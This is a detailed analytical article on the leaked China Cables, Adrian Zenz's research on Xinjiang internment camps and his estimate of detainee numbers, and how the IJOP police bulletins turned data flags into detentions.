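# Adrian Zenz, the China Cables and Xinjiang's Integrated Joint Operations Platform

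## The Xinjiang camps, the policing system and the 2019 leak

The China Cables are six leaked Chinese government documents about the mass detention of Uyghurs and other Muslim minorities in Xinjiang, in China's far northwest. The International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), a non-profit in Washington, published them on 24 November 2019 with 17 media partners in 14 countries. The longest document, usually called the telegram, is a secret manual for running internment camps. Four are secret briefings, called the bulletins, with instructions for local officials on how to act on the output of a police data system, the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP). The last is a court document. Adrian Zenz, a German researcher, was among the first people outside China to see the files. He helped to authenticate them and, on the day they were published, released a paper that drew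 on the telegram.

### Xinjiang and the internment campaign

The Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people of nearly 11 million who speak a Turkic language. In 1953 they made up more than 75 per cent of Xinjiang's population, while Han Chinese, the national majority, made up 7 per cent. After decades of Han migration, the shares are about 45 and 42 per cent, according to the UN human rights office's assessment of the region (OHCHR 2022). Uyghurs have long faced discrimination in work and politics, and tensions have at times turned violent. In July 2009 Uyghurs rioted in Urumqi, the regional capital, and killed nearly 200 people, most of them Han. From 2013 Uyghur attackers killed dozens of civilians in several Chinese cities, and dozens of Uyghurs abroad reportedly joined the Islamic State. In 2014 militants bombed a railway station in Urumqi hours after China's president, Xi Jinping, finished a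 visit to the region.

That May the government began its "Strike Hard" campaign against terrorism. Human Rights Watch reported in *China* (2018) that the campaign went far beyond terrorism and that officials pursued anyone they suspected of political disloyalty, which could include Uyghurs who peacefully expressed their religion or culture. The campaign grew harsher after August 2016, when Chen Quanguo, previously posted in Tibet, became the region's Communist Party secretary. In February 2017 Zhu Hailun, Xinjiang's top security official, told thousands of armed police at a rally in Urumqi that terrorists and separatists would be "smashed to pieces".

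Human Rights Watch dates the first detentions in "political education centers" to about April 2016, but mass internment began a year later, in the spring of 2017. Police took people from their homes, at checkpoints and at the border, and officials held them in camps without charge or trial. By May 2019 Human Rights Watch was citing credible estimates of up to one million detainees. Zenz's *Public Security Minister’s Speech Describes Xi Jinping’s Direction of Mass Detentions* (ChinaFile, 2022) analyses a leaked 2018 speech that lends support to a total between one and two million.

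The government justifies the camps as a way to prevent terrorism. It kept them secret at first. In August 2018 it told a UN committee that vocational training centres existed for people who had committed "minor offences", and in October Xinjiang's governor publicly acknowledged a system of training institutions for de-radicalisation. In a March 2019 white paper, quoted by OHCHR, the government counted thousands of attacks in Xinjiang between 1990 and the end of 2016 and reported arresting 12,995 terrorists since 2014. It has also said that no terrorist incident has occurred in the region since 2016. The earlier attacks were real, but the white paper also lists the punishment of 30,645 people for "illegal religious activities" among its achievements, so it counts action against religious practice as success against terrorism. The lack of attacks since 2016 does not show that the camps were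 the cause, because the government also recalled passports, set up new checkpoints and added thousands of police in the same period.

IJOP is part of that build-up. It collects data from security cameras, checkpoints, devices that detect nearby phones and computers, and officials' visits to people's homes, and it draws on existing records of health, banking, vehicles and family planning. It then marks some people as suspicious and "pushes" their names to officials (flagging). Local officials are supposed to check each name (verification), often the same day, before anyone decides whether to detain, watch or release the person. The supplier is a wholly owned subsidiary of China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC), a state-owned military contractor. Human Rights Watch first made the system public in February 2018, using police procurement notices, officials' work reports and interviews.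 Two interviewees had watched it generate lists of people for the police to round up. Human Rights Watch mostly could not tell how the system chose the names.

### The six documents

ICIJ gave these particulars of the files. "Secret" is the middle of three grades in the Chinese system.

| Document | Date | Length | Secrecy grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The telegram | November 2017 | 9 pages | Secret |
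| Bulletin No. 2 | 16 June 2017 | 2½ pages | Secret |
| Bulletins Nos. 9, 14 and 20 | June 2017 | about 8½ pages together | Secret |
| Court document | 2018 | probably 4 pages | Unclassified |

The whole set runs to 24 pages, according to a New York Times story whose text News Sniffer preserves. Five of the documents fill 20 pages, which leaves four for the last one. The court document is in Uyghur and the rest are in Chinese.

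Xinjiang's Political and Legal Affairs Commission, the party committee that oversees the police and courts, issued the telegram, and Zhu approved it. Its title refers to "standardizing" vocational training centres, and it calls detainees "students" who "graduate", but its orders are those of a prison. Staff must double-lock dormitory doors, leave no blind spots in the video surveillance, and control detainees during classes, meals, toilet breaks and family visits so that nobody escapes. Detainees earn and lose points for study, discipline and "ideological transformation", and the points affect family contact and release. They must stay at least a year before moving on to three to six months of intensive skills training, and local police are to keep them in sight for a year after release. Staff may not bring phones or cameras into the teaching areas or aggregate important data about the camps.

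Both the telegram and the bulletins mention IJOP. *A Xinjiang scholar’s close reading of the China Cables* (Darren Byler, 2019), an anthropologist's commentary on the telegram's 25 points, drew attention to the rules for leaving. A team of staff evaluates the detainee, and officials consult IJOP. If neither step turns up a new problem, the case goes to county and then prefecture officials, who decide on the next placement. The bulletins deal mainly with how people came under suspicion, so together the documents show IJOP being used both before detention and when officials consider whether a detainee can leave.

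The court document records the case of a Uyghur man in Qakilik County, in southern Xinjiang, who had urged his co-workers to pray, to avoid pornography and to keep away from people who did not pray. Those co-workers were the witnesses against him. He got ten years in prison for inciting "extreme thoughts" and ethnic hatred.

### How the files reached ICIJ

ICIJ does not comment on its sources, and its *Read the China Cables Documents* attributes the files only to "a chain of exiled Uighurs". Asiye Abdulaheb, a former journalist from Urumqi who lives in the Netherlands, later named herself as one link in that chain and told her story to the newspaper de Volkskrant. *Woman in Netherlands says she leaked secret Chinese documents on Uighur 're-education'* (Lehren, 2019) reported it in English on 7 December 2019. She gave a fuller account in her *Witness Statement* (Abdulahad, 2022) to the Uyghur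 Tribunal, an independent inquiry in London that spelled her name "Abdulahad".

By that account, a source inside China sent the files to someone abroad, who tried several people without success and then sent them to her on 23 June 2019. Reporters she approached did not respond. She posted a single page with Zhu's signature on Twitter to see what would happen. Two Xinjiang specialists, Zenz and the historian Rian Thum, wrote to her, and both asked her to take the page down. She sent them the 24 pages. Thum put her in touch with a reporter, whom she remembered as working for the New York Times. After the reporter and Zenz had talked, they decided to bring in ICIJ.

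Zenz has a doctorate in social anthropology from Cambridge and studies China's policy towards its ethnic minorities, largely from Chinese-language government sources. ChinaFile lists an earlier book on Tibetan education. In July 2019 he signed his work as an independent researcher. By November his byline, like the later one on *The Karakax List* (2020), listed him as senior fellow in China studies at the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, an anti-communist organisation in Washington. His part in the leak matters because ICIJ also presented him as one of the experts who confirmed it. In ICIJ's *Uighur Woman Tells Dutch Newspaper She Shared Leaked Chinese Government Documents* he said that he had not given ICIJ the files. That fits Abdulaheb's account, in which Zenz advised on where they should go. But he had read them months before publication and was using the telegram in his own research,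 so he was not an outside reviewer.

Abdulaheb also testified that in September 2019 an old friend of her former husband invited him to Dubai, where Chinese security agents threatened him and gave him a USB stick for her computer. The couple handed it to the Dutch police. She offered the episode as further proof that the documents were real. It is weak proof, since a government might also go after someone spreading forgeries, and the details of the Dubai meeting come from the couple themselves.

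### Authentication

ICIJ held the files for "many months" while it checked them, its lead reporter said in an interview with Tiezzi (2019), *Bethany Allen-Ebrahimian*. In the most exacting check that ICIJ described, James Mulvenon, an expert in authenticating classified Chinese documents, compared the form of the Chinese-language files with that of others he knew. He told ICIJ that they conformed "100%" to every template for such documents he had come across. That test would catch a clumsy forgery but might miss one copied from real templates, and ICIJ published Mulvenon's verdict without the comparison behind it. ICIJ's main report places him at SOS International, a contractor for US intelligence and other government agencies (another ICIJ page gives his employer as Defense Group Inc), so he was not a disinterested academic.

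Zenz had spent years studying Xinjiang's budgets, tenders and official reports, so he could test the content of the files. In *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* (2019), he found the telegram consistent with public government documents and with local spreadsheets of detainees. Those spreadsheets did not come from Abdulaheb, so their agreement with the telegram is stronger evidence than Zenz's general endorsement of the files. However, the paper's summary names the telegram as its only classified source and does not mention the bulletins.

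The evidence that the signature is Zhu's is limited. ICIJ reported that two people who had seen his signature before were certain this one was his, but they had spoken to ICIJ's sources, and ICIJ relayed their opinion without naming them. A signature can also be copied from a genuine page. The "several intelligence sources" ICIJ cites in support are even weaker as public evidence, because nobody outside ICIJ knows which services they worked for, what they compared, or whether they reached their views separately.

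In work that gets less attention, ICIJ also compared the files with state media and public notices of the time and reviewed their contents with former detainees and camp employees, according to an Associated Press story carried by WHYY as *Secret documents reveal how China mass detention camps work* (2019). Byler also found many matches between the telegram and detainees' accounts, such as the three security zones through which people moved and the compulsory haircuts. These matches alone prove little, because much of the testimony was already public and a forger could have worked from it. The mismatches are better evidence that the telegram is genuine. In it, officials promise a weekly phone call with relatives and set a minimum stay of one year, while former detainees described months of silence and, in some cases, earlier release. Real orders are often not followed, and someone inventing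 a document to incriminate the government would have had little reason to include the phone calls.

China's embassy in London called the files "pure fabrication and fake news" and said there were "no such documents or orders for the so-called 'detention camps'". It said Xinjiang had no detention camps, only training centres where the trainees' personal freedom was "fully guaranteed". In the long passages of its response that ICIJ printed, the embassy did not identify a wrong date, office, seal or phrase in any of the six documents. The foreign ministry's spokesman, Geng Shuang, accused the media of smearing China's counter-terrorism work and called Xinjiang an internal affair. The Global Times, a state newspaper, accused Zenz and Byler of working for a US intelligence agency. Even if true, an accusation about motive would not explain where 24 pages of correctly formatted documents came from.

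The best later evidence concerns the telegram. In *The Xinjiang Police Files* (2022), Zenz published part of a huge cache that an anonymous hacker had taken from police computers in two Xinjiang counties. It includes instructions for police at one camp that cover every situation in which the telegram requires staff to prevent escapes, from classes and meals to medical treatment and family visits. Zenz conceded that comparing documents in this way has limits as a test of authenticity, since a hostile party could fabricate evidence from published material. The telegram had by then been public for more than two years. But the size of the cache makes fabrication hard to believe, as it contains tens of thousands of files, with more than 5,000 photographs of people the police had taken in. Journalists also tested the cache independently. The BBC called the numbers of more than 150 police officers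 and officials, and several confirmed their names and posts, according to VOA, though the media outlets could not verify everything.

The bulletins have no such close match. They describe IJOP sending officials lists of names to investigate, which agrees with what Human Rights Watch had learned from its interviews by early 2018. This supports the bulletins' account of the system, but not their specific figures.

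In its 2022 assessment, OHCHR considered the China Cables along with four other leaks from Xinjiang. It took steps to verify some of the documents and judged these "highly likely to be authentic". It could not verify others, though it found no sign that they were false. It did not say which of the China Cables fell into which group, and it used none of the leaked documents as the sole basis for a finding.

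## What Zenz's paper argues from government documents

In *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts*, Zenz set out to refute the Chinese government's description of the camps as schools that people attend by choice, using the government's own documents. He drew on public documents that officials had written for a domestic audience, such as budgets, construction tenders and work reports. He also had the telegram and a cache of more than 25,000 local government files. He obtained the cache in 2019, and most of the files came from rural parts of Hotan, Kashgar and Kizilsu prefectures.

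These sources make up for some of each other's weaknesses. The telegram contains orders that local officials may have ignored, but the budgets and tenders show counties paying for guards and fences, so at least some of the orders took effect. The local files cover individual households, and many are spreadsheets that list names, ages, identity numbers and who is in "re-education". Officials filled them in because higher levels of government wanted reports on poverty, welfare and unpaid debts, so they often mentioned internment to explain something else, such as a bad debt, and had little reason to invent it. For example, one farmer in Yarkand County borrowed 40,000 RMB in October 2016 to buy farm machinery. Officials interned him the next year, the machinery stood idle and the family could not repay the loan on schedule.

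Outsiders could not check most of the cache, because Zenz replaced the file references with code numbers to protect his source and wrote only that he might publish the data later. But most of his public documents come with web addresses and archived copies. The lack of outside checks on the cache matters little for his account of what the camps were like, which public documents support well, but a lot for his estimate of how many people were in them.

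### Official language and the title

Zenz decoded abbreviations in local files, which use Latin letters for sensitive terms, such as "JP" for *jiaopei* (education and training, meaning a camp) and "PX" for people sentenced to prison. Some government websites replaced part of the camps' name with an asterisk or a row of diamonds. Qapqal County published monthly welfare tables with a column for "persons in education and training", but left the column's heading blank after February 2018. Zenz interpreted all of this as concealment. He went too far in calling concealment the only conceivable reason for the abbreviations, since clerks shorten long terms anyway, but the diamonds and the blank heading are hard to explain otherwise.

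The title comes from the 2017 work report in which the justice bureau of Xinyuan County told officials to "wash brains, cleanse hearts, support the right, remove the evil". The translation is literal, and the first two characters are the ordinary Chinese word for brainwashing. A footnote cites a plan from Ili Prefecture with almost the same slogan, so the phrase was probably not one clerk's own wording.

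Zenz also wrote that at least five official websites describe the camps as places that "wash clean the brains" of people under extremist influence. This is weaker evidence because the footnote gives a single Chinese sentence for all five sites, and a closer translation is that the centres clear extremist religious ideas out of people's minds. That still describes indoctrination, but in milder terms than Zenz's English.

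### Detention, guards and the minimum term

Local reports leave little doubt that people were in the camps against their will. Officials visiting villages recorded gifts of food and coal to the families of prisoners and "trainees", and some wrote "detained trainees". Other documents grouped camp detainees with convicts and people in police detention as the "three types of persons". Zenz found no document in which anyone agreed to enter a camp or asked for leave, though this alone would prove little, because such forms might exist but not be public. However, the telegram contradicts the Chinese embassy in London, which said that trainees could go home regularly and take leave to look after their children. According to ICIJ, the telegram allows detainees out only for illness and "other special circumstances", and requires staff to accompany and monitor them.

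The telegram is dated 5 November 2017 and carries the highest of four urgency grades, which gave officials one day to process it. It requires camps to sort detainees into three zones of increasing strictness and to use "assault-style" re-education on those who resist. Detainees must have a fixed bed, classroom seat and place in the queue. They must confess and repent of past behaviour, and increasingly use Mandarin in daily life. Staff must combine technology with undercover methods to detect trouble in advance.

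The telegram tells staff to "never allow abnormal deaths". ICIJ listed this among provisions for detainees' health, next to rules on hygiene and epidemics, while Byler took it to mean that staff should pass off any deaths as natural. The wording supports ICIJ's reading better, since it forbids the deaths and gives no instruction on how to report them. Byler also observes, with better support, that the telegram forbids attacks on staff but sets no matching limit on force by staff against detainees.

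In its budget for 2019, Poskam County planned to employ 212 teachers and 435 security guards in its camps. The summary of *Wash Brains, Cleanse Hearts* on the website of Zenz's employer gives these hiring targets as actual staff numbers. Qira County assigned 810 of its 2,619 assistant police officers to camps in 2018 and expected to spend 36.1 million RMB on their wages, nearly three times its whole budget for ordinary vocational education. New "education and training bureaus" ran the camps with money from domestic security budgets. A notice from Aksu City lists the camps with prisons and detention centres, and puts ordinary vocational schools in a separate group under the education bureau. This may be the simplest evidence in the paper, because the city was only sorting its institutions by who ran them.

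Zenz also calculated a minimum term of 15 to 18 months by adding the telegram's one-year minimum to the three to six months of skills training that follow "graduation". He noted that this fits the gap between the start of mass internment in April 2017 and the first official videos of successful trainees in October 2018. The fit is weak support at best, since the government had other reasons to start publicising the camps that month, including foreign criticism. The figure is also only the minimum under the rules, which some camps did not follow. The order of events matters more, because it is odd for intensive job training to start only after a year spent on other things if job training was the purpose of the camps.

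### Who the officials interned

The best data on individuals comes from spreadsheets covering six Uyghur villages in Yarkand County in 2018. Of 3,249 adults, 511 (15.7 per cent) were in a camp, a detention centre or prison. The rate was 25.4 per cent among heads of household and 17.3 per cent among sons and sons-in-law, but only 4.1 per cent among wives and 2.4 per cent among daughters and daughters-in-law. About 90 per cent of those in custody were men. People aged 40 or over made up 49 per cent of those in custody, compared with 34.5 per cent of those still at home, and the oldest detainee was 77.

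Men also made up most of the people on two lists compiled by Uyghur campaigners and researchers abroad, though their share was lower, at 72 and 77 per cent. So the young women who often appear in official videos of the camps were not typical detainees, at least in these places. A programme to teach young adults job skills would have taken people in their early twenties rather than their fathers.

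Zenz also concluded that the state was deliberately removing male authority figures from families. The spreadsheets cannot show whether this is true, because they record where people were but mostly not why officials had sent them there. A campaign against unapproved prayer or foreign travel might also have affected middle-aged men most, even if officials had no plan to target heads of household.

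### The estimate of 900,000 to 1.8 million

Zenz estimated that between 900,000 and 1.8 million people had spent time in extrajudicial internment since spring 2017. That is 7.7 to 15.4 per cent of adults in Xinjiang's Turkic minorities and the Hui, a Chinese-speaking Muslim group. The figures cover camps and police detention centres but not prisons. He called the upper limit both "speculative" and "eminently defensible".

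To reach the upper limit he assumed an internment rate for each kind of area:

| Group and area | Assumed share of adults in internment |
|---|---|
| Turkic minorities, where they are at least 40% of the population | 16% |
| Turkic minorities, where they are 30–40% | 12.5% |
| Turkic minorities, where they are under 30% | 10% |
| Hui, everywhere | 4.5% |

He multiplied these rates by the adult population from census data and scaled the result up to 2019. This gave 1.6 million people interned at the same time. He then assumed that a tenth of everyone ever interned had already left, mostly for forced labour, which added 177,000 and brought the total to about 1.8 million.

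The estimate depends on the assumed rates, and the evidence for them comes mainly from a handful of rural places where nearly everyone is Uyghur. Rates across the six Yarkand villages ranged from 8.5 to 28.4 per cent. The rate was 16.9 per cent in a village in Akto County and 21.3 per cent in a town in Aksu, but the Aksu list covered only poor households that had lost their welfare payments, and internment was one of the reasons for losing them. The lists also include people in prison, whom the estimate is meant to exclude. Zenz put them at about 5 per cent of the total. Without them, the Yarkand figure is 14.9 per cent, slightly below the 16 per cent that he applied to every area with a large Turkic population. He argued that the Yarkand average was too low because the largest village had an unusually low rate, and that the other five averaged 18.2 per cent, though leaving out the lowest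 village would raise any average.

Zenz had no comparable data for the cities. He wrote that rates there were "likely lower", but assumed at least 10 per cent because witnesses reported more detentions and spending on detention centres had risen steeply. The paper contains no calculation for its minimum of 900,000, which is exactly half of the upper limit.

Zenz checked the total of 1.6 million detainees against the number of facilities. With 1,300 to 1,400 facilities, each would hold about 1,200 people, which he thought realistic given the overcrowding that witnesses described. But he got the number of facilities largely by assuming one camp for every county and township, plus a detention centre for each county or larger unit. The check shows that the total is physically possible, but it does not make 1.6 million any likelier than 800,000.

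#### The food subsidies

A better check comes from Xinjiang's budget, which is public. In 2018 the regional government gave its minority prefectures 1.59 billion RMB to feed people in the vocational centres. Dividing that sum by the cost of feeding one person for a year gives the average number of people it could support:

people fed = 1.59 billion ÷ (365 × daily food cost in RMB)

Zenz had no figure for what the camps spent per person, so he tried three.

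| Daily food cost | Reason for the figure | People fed |
|---|---|---|
| 11 RMB | Allowance for an ordinary Chinese soldier | About 395,000 |
| 5.5 RMB | Half the soldier's allowance | About 790,000 |
| 4.5 RMB | Three very poor meals at 1.5 RMB each | About 970,000 |

The result more than doubles from the first row to the last, although the evidence is the same. Zenz thought half the soldier's allowance "more than likely" because former detainees described small portions of bad food. That is reasonable, but the allowance figure is uncertain because his source is a China Daily page from July 2007, eleven years before the budget. If the army was spending more on food by 2018, the first row should be lower, but extra money from prefectures and counties would raise all three rows.

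He also presented the result more boldly than before. The calculation first appeared in July, in *Brainwashing, Police Guards and Coercive Internment*, where Zenz (2019) summed it up as enough food for "several hundred thousand or more persons". That wording was better than the November summary, which puts the number fed by the same subsidy at "just under one million" without mentioning that this requires the cheapest of the three diets.

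Even so, the subsidy is the paper's strongest evidence that very many people were detained. It does not depend on the secret files or on a handful of villages. The average number of detainees would fall below 100,000 only if the government had spent about 44 RMB a day on each, four times the soldier's allowance in Zenz's source. The subsidy also covers only the officially acknowledged centres, whereas Zenz counted up to eight types of facility, though he conceded that some may differ only in name.

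The subsidy gives less support to the upper limit. Kashgar Prefecture received 666 million RMB, enough to feed 166,000 people at the soldier's rate, or 5.4 per cent of its adults. On the cheapest diet, it would feed about 13 per cent. For the share to reach the 16 per cent that Zenz assumed for such areas, the rest would have to be in other facilities or fed at local expense, which is possible but not shown in the budget.

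### Criticism and later evidence

The most serious objection to the estimate is therefore that Zenz projected rates from a few southern villages onto a region of 25 million people, a weakness he partly concedes with the word "speculative". He replies that several kinds of evidence point the same way, including budgets, satellite images of growing compounds and witness accounts. This evidence does point to mass internment, but none of it can establish whether 1 million or 1.8 million people were interned.

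Zenz's upper limit for the number of people detained also rose, from 1.06 million in May 2018 to 1.5 million in July 2019 and 1.8 million that November. He attributed the last increase to newer population figures, the addition of the Hui and the new spreadsheets. Some readers took the upper limit as a count. *The role of AI in China's crackdown on Uighurs* (Yang, 2019), a Financial Times article published on 12 December 2019, gave "about 1.8 million" as the number of people detained, without calling it an upper limit.

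Later evidence has supported the scale of the estimate without making it much more precise. The public security minister's leaked 2018 speech, which Zenz analysed in 2022, fits a total of one to two million. *The conceptual evolution of poverty alleviation through labour transfer* (2023), a journal article on forced labour, uses the same range but cites Zenz for it, so it adds no independent support. In February 2022 Zenz also corrected the 2019 paper. He removed release data from a database of victims, because it included releases from other kinds of detention, and based the 10 per cent release rate on a leaked list from Karakax County instead. The total stayed the same. Since that list shows "significant shares" of detainees released by mid-2019, 10 per cent looks like a cautious guess. If 1.6 million people were still interned, a higher release rate would mean that more people had been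 interned overall. But much of his village data dates from 2018, and some of the people it counts may have been released by 2019, which would make the 1.6 million too high.

Zenz's employer and his politics are fair grounds for caution. He works for the Victims of Communism Memorial Foundation, which exists to oppose governments like China's, and he did not write as a neutral observer. His conclusion places Xi Jinping alongside Hitler, Stalin and Mao, holds him responsible for torture, rape and murder, and ends with a line from the Bible. The budgets and spreadsheets do not prove such a strong claim about Xi's personal role. But the July version, which Zenz signed as an independent researcher, already had the title phrase, the guard budgets and the food calculation, so these did not originate with the foundation. Readers can check most of the public documents themselves, but they have to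 take his word for much of the village data, so his reputation matters more there.

Beijing has mostly attacked Zenz himself. The Global Times, for example, accused him of working for US intelligence. The government has also denied that its vocational centres hold a million people. Zenz thought the denial was probably true but misleading, because his total also included detention centres and other camps. His answer is sound, but it fits poorly with a summary in which the food subsidy feeds nearly a million people in the vocational centres alone.

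### What Zenz wrote about IJOP

Zenz mentions IJOP once in the paper, where he lists the telegram's check for "new problems" among the conditions for leaving a camp. Byler reads the telegram as requiring staff to enter information about departing detainees into IJOP, which also monitors people's movements through checkpoints.

The paper's evidence shows that officials were already singling people out for re-education before the mass campaign. Tekes County counted 722 "re-education focus persons" in late 2015, about 5 per cent of its Uyghur adults, and one village in Maralbexi County sent 110 of its 1,750 residents to a re-education school in 2016. Zenz does not describe how officials chose these people, and the paper does not discuss the bulletins or explain how IJOP flagged anyone.

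Zenz's public comments at the time were also about the camps. In July 2019 he warned that Beijing was promoting its "surveillance and security technology" as a model for other countries, but did not discuss how it picked out suspects. On 24 November he told ICIJ that the leak showed a plan "from the onset" to lock detainees in and keep them for at least a year. In an Associated Press story that the Los Angeles Times carried that day, he called the policy "a form of cultural genocide". ICIJ sought comment on IJOP from other people, including Mulvenon and Maya Wang of Human Rights Watch. ICIJ's report that the system selected people for detention is based on the bulletins, and Zenz's paper neither supports nor contradicts it.

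## What the four police bulletins show

The four bulletins are the only documents in the China Cables that connect IJOP's lists with numbers of people detained. A command centre under Xinjiang's party committee issued them between 16 and 29 June 2017, about two months after mass internment began. Zhu Hailun added handwritten notes telling local party and police chiefs to act on the bulletins. ICIJ's English translations are rough (one line gets Zhu's name wrong), but the bulletins break most totals down by prefecture, so readers can check the arithmetic. The prefecture figures add up exactly in Nos. 2, 9 and 20, but not quite in No. 14, the most important of the four.

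### No. 2: people with ties abroad

The Xinjiang Autonomous Regional Party Committee's *"Integrated Joint Operation Platform" Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 2* (2017) reports on two groups of people from Xinjiang who had dealt with Chinese consulates. One group was 1,535 people who had taken foreign nationality and applied for visas to China. Of these, 637 had entered the country since June 2016. Officials had established that 75 were still in China, including 26 Turkish and 23 Australian citizens. They could not rule out that the other 562 were also still there, partly because some might have more than one identity.

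The other group was 4,341 people abroad who had obtained valid papers from a Chinese embassy or consulate. The bulletin lists 1,707 of them as having "not yet left the country", which seems to mean that they had come back to China and were still there. Local officials had to check the people in both groups one by one, and their orders for anyone they could not clear depended on citizenship and location:

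| Person | Order if officials could not rule out terrorism |
|---|---|
| Foreign national who had cancelled Chinese citizenship | Deport |
| Foreign national who had not cancelled it | Send to "concentrated education and training" and examine |
| Holder of consular papers, still abroad | Arrest at the border |
| Holder of consular papers, back in China | Send to "concentrated education and training" and examine |

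ICIJ concluded that interning foreign nationals was an explicit policy. That is correct for people who held a foreign passport but had not given up their Chinese citizenship. China does not recognise dual nationality and regards them as its own citizens. The rest were to be deported. The Irish Times' *China Cables* wrongly counted the 75 foreign citizens among the 4,341 people with consular papers.

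The bulletin ends with a standing rule that officials run the same check on anyone from Xinjiang who took a foreign passport, or who asked a consulate for a visa or replacement papers. If they could not rule out terrorism, they were to arrest the person at the border or refuse the application. A Uyghur student abroad who renewed a passport would have set off a terrorism check at home. The bulletin shows that consular records reached IJOP, but it does not show that consular staff chose whom to investigate.

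### No. 9: closed accounts

The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 9* (2017), dated 21 June and headed "Disconnect", reports that 4,122 people had each used a single identity card to open and close an account at least three times since September 2015. The translation does not specify the kind of account, but phone accounts are most likely, since the rest of the bulletin is about communication. More than three quarters of these people had their household registration in Kashgar, Hotan or Aksu, in southern Xinjiang.

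The bulletin also reports that officials had shut down "9.13" for 1,552 people, but it doesn't explain the term. It says communication between Xinjiang and abroad had fallen to fewer than ten people a day after network blocks and the removal of "harmful software". That figure cannot include every call and message from a region of 25 million people, so it probably refers to one app or to a group the police were already watching.

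Local officials had to review everyone on both lists, secure evidence against anyone they suspected of terrorism, and report detentions within three days. The order did not require them to report how many people they had cleared.

### No. 20: users of Zapya

Zapya, known in Chinese as Kuai Ya, is an app that lets nearby phones exchange files without an internet connection. The authorities believed people were using it to share violent extremist recordings. The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (2017), dated 29 June, gives the results of a search for its users since July 2016. The search found 1,869,310 Uyghur users, about one in six of all Uyghurs. The police screened these users against their other records and found that 40,557, about 2 per cent, had "harmful tags". Local officials had three days to check those people one by one. The bulletin is an order, so it does not record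 how many they then detained.

Several accounts confuse these numbers. The Strategist's *Exposing the Chinese government's oppression of Xinjiang's Uyghurs* (2021), an article on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, put the number of people flagged for using Zapya at 1,869,310, which is 46 times the correct figure. ICIJ wrote that the system had flagged hundreds of thousands "merely for using certain popular mobile phone apps". But No. 20 is the only bulletin that names an app, and using the app put someone on its list for checking only if they also had another tag.

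About two thirds of the 40,557 were people the bulletin calls "criminal detainees", so the police already had records on them. Another 5,576 had links to "unauthorised imams", those without state approval. This separate search also flagged 1,597 people for repeatedly closing accounts, the behaviour described in Bulletin No. 9. The police counted only 32 people who had joined terrorist organisations.

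People without a prior record may still have suffered for using such apps. The Strategist describes Anayit Abliz, an 18-year-old from Urumqi whom officials caught using a file-sharing app in 2017. They interned him, and his neighbourhood committee later "sentenced" him to three years in prison. Committee officials visited his family six times in one week in February 2018, according to Radio Free Asia's *Report documents extensive grassroots policing of Uyghurs in Xinjiang*. Neither account mentions whether he had other tags, so his case does not show whether using the app was enough on its own to get him interned.

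### No. 14: one week in southern Xinjiang

The committee's *Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14* (2017) is the only one of the four that records what officials did with the people IJOP named. Between 19 and 25 June 2017, IJOP sent counties and cities in four southern prefectures the names of 24,412 "suspicious persons". By the end of the week, officials had sent 15,683 (64 per cent) to camps, criminally detained 706 (3 per cent) and put 2,096 (9 per cent) under "preventative surveillance". The bulletin lists another 5,508 (23 per cent) as "temporarily unable to be detained". The remaining 419 (2 per cent) fall into none of these categories.

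| Prefecture | Flagged | Sent to camps | Criminally detained | "Temporarily unable to be detained" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 (68%) | none listed | 4,156 (25%) |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 (75%) | 542 (17%) | 237 (7%) |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 (28%) | 85 (3%) | 825 (32%) |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 (55%) | 79 (3%) | 290 (12%) |
| Total given | 24,412 | 15,683 (64%) | 706 (3%) | 5,508 (23%) |

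The prefecture figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the stated total. The difference barely changes the percentages, but it would raise the number of people missing from the categories from 419 to 619. In the last column, the translation lists Kashgar twice and omits Kizilsu, so the 825 almost certainly belongs to Kizilsu. The surveillance figures are less reliable, because they exceed their stated total by 52 and two of the three also appear in the last column, probably through a copying error. Only Kashgar's surveillance figure of 1,033 looks reliable, because it makes the prefecture's outcomes add up to exactly 16,354. If it is right, Kashgar recorded clearing no one that week.

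ICIJ described the 706 as formally arrested, but criminal detention is an earlier step in Chinese law. In the court case that ICIJ published with the bulletins, police detained the defendant in August 2017 and formally arrested him a month later.

The bulletin gives six problems that came up when officials tried to check the names:

- The person had moved away, changed household registration or left.
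- The phone was not in its user's real name, or the person did not match the identity papers.
- The person was using someone else's papers.
- The person was dead, but somebody else was still using the papers.
- The person was a public official, a university student or someone else who was "difficult to handle".
- Officials could not find out who the person was.

ICIJ attributed the gap between the number flagged and the number detained to these problems. That is probably right for most of the 5,508, but the bulletin does not give a number for each problem. It also includes complaints about neglected checks, "mediocre handling" and a "fearful mood", which in context probably means that officials were avoiding difficult cases.

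### From flag to detention

Together, the bulletins show most of the steps between a database entry and detention in a camp. The process began with a regional search for people who shared some feature, such as a consular application or an app on their phone. The police compared the results with existing IJOP tags, sorted the names by place and sent them to the prefectures and counties. In handwritten notes, Zhu put the party's political and legal committees in charge of the local response.

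Police, village work teams and the "ten household joint defence" (groups of ten households that keep watch together) carried out the verification. Bulletin No. 14 told them to enter homes and question people. They then had to decide, based on the type and "harmful weights" of a person's tags, whether to put the person in criminal detention, send them to a camp, hold them for interrogation or apply "prevention and control". Having several tags called for a harsher measure, especially if the police thought the person belonged to a gang. The bulletin does not give the weights or a threshold for any of the measures.

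Officials then reported the results to their superiors. They also had to enter people they considered unreliable into IJOP for "technical control", so that the system would issue warnings about them later. Someone they checked and left at home could so end up with a worse record than before the visit. The police were also to combine data on suspects' behaviour and relationships into a "chain of evidence" for prosecutors, which meant that the data that had made someone a suspect could also be used against them in court.

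### The "ruled out" standard

Two of the bulletins tell officials what to do if a check is inconclusive. Bulletin No. 2 orders that people whose "suspected terrorism cannot be ruled out" be sent to a camp, deported or arrested at the border. Bulletin No. 20 tells officials to secure evidence and use the law against Zapya users they suspect of terrorism, and to put users they cannot "at the moment" clear of suspicion into "concentrated training" while the police investigate further.

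Under these orders, being flagged made a person a suspect, and a lack of evidence either way led to internment. In an ordinary criminal case, the police have to release a suspect if they do not find enough evidence. People on the list had to be shown to be harmless, which is hard for anyone and harder when, as ICIJ pointed out, none of the leaked documents defines terrorism or extremism. A man whose cousin had moved to Turkey might be able to explain the connection, but he could not know what explanation would be enough.

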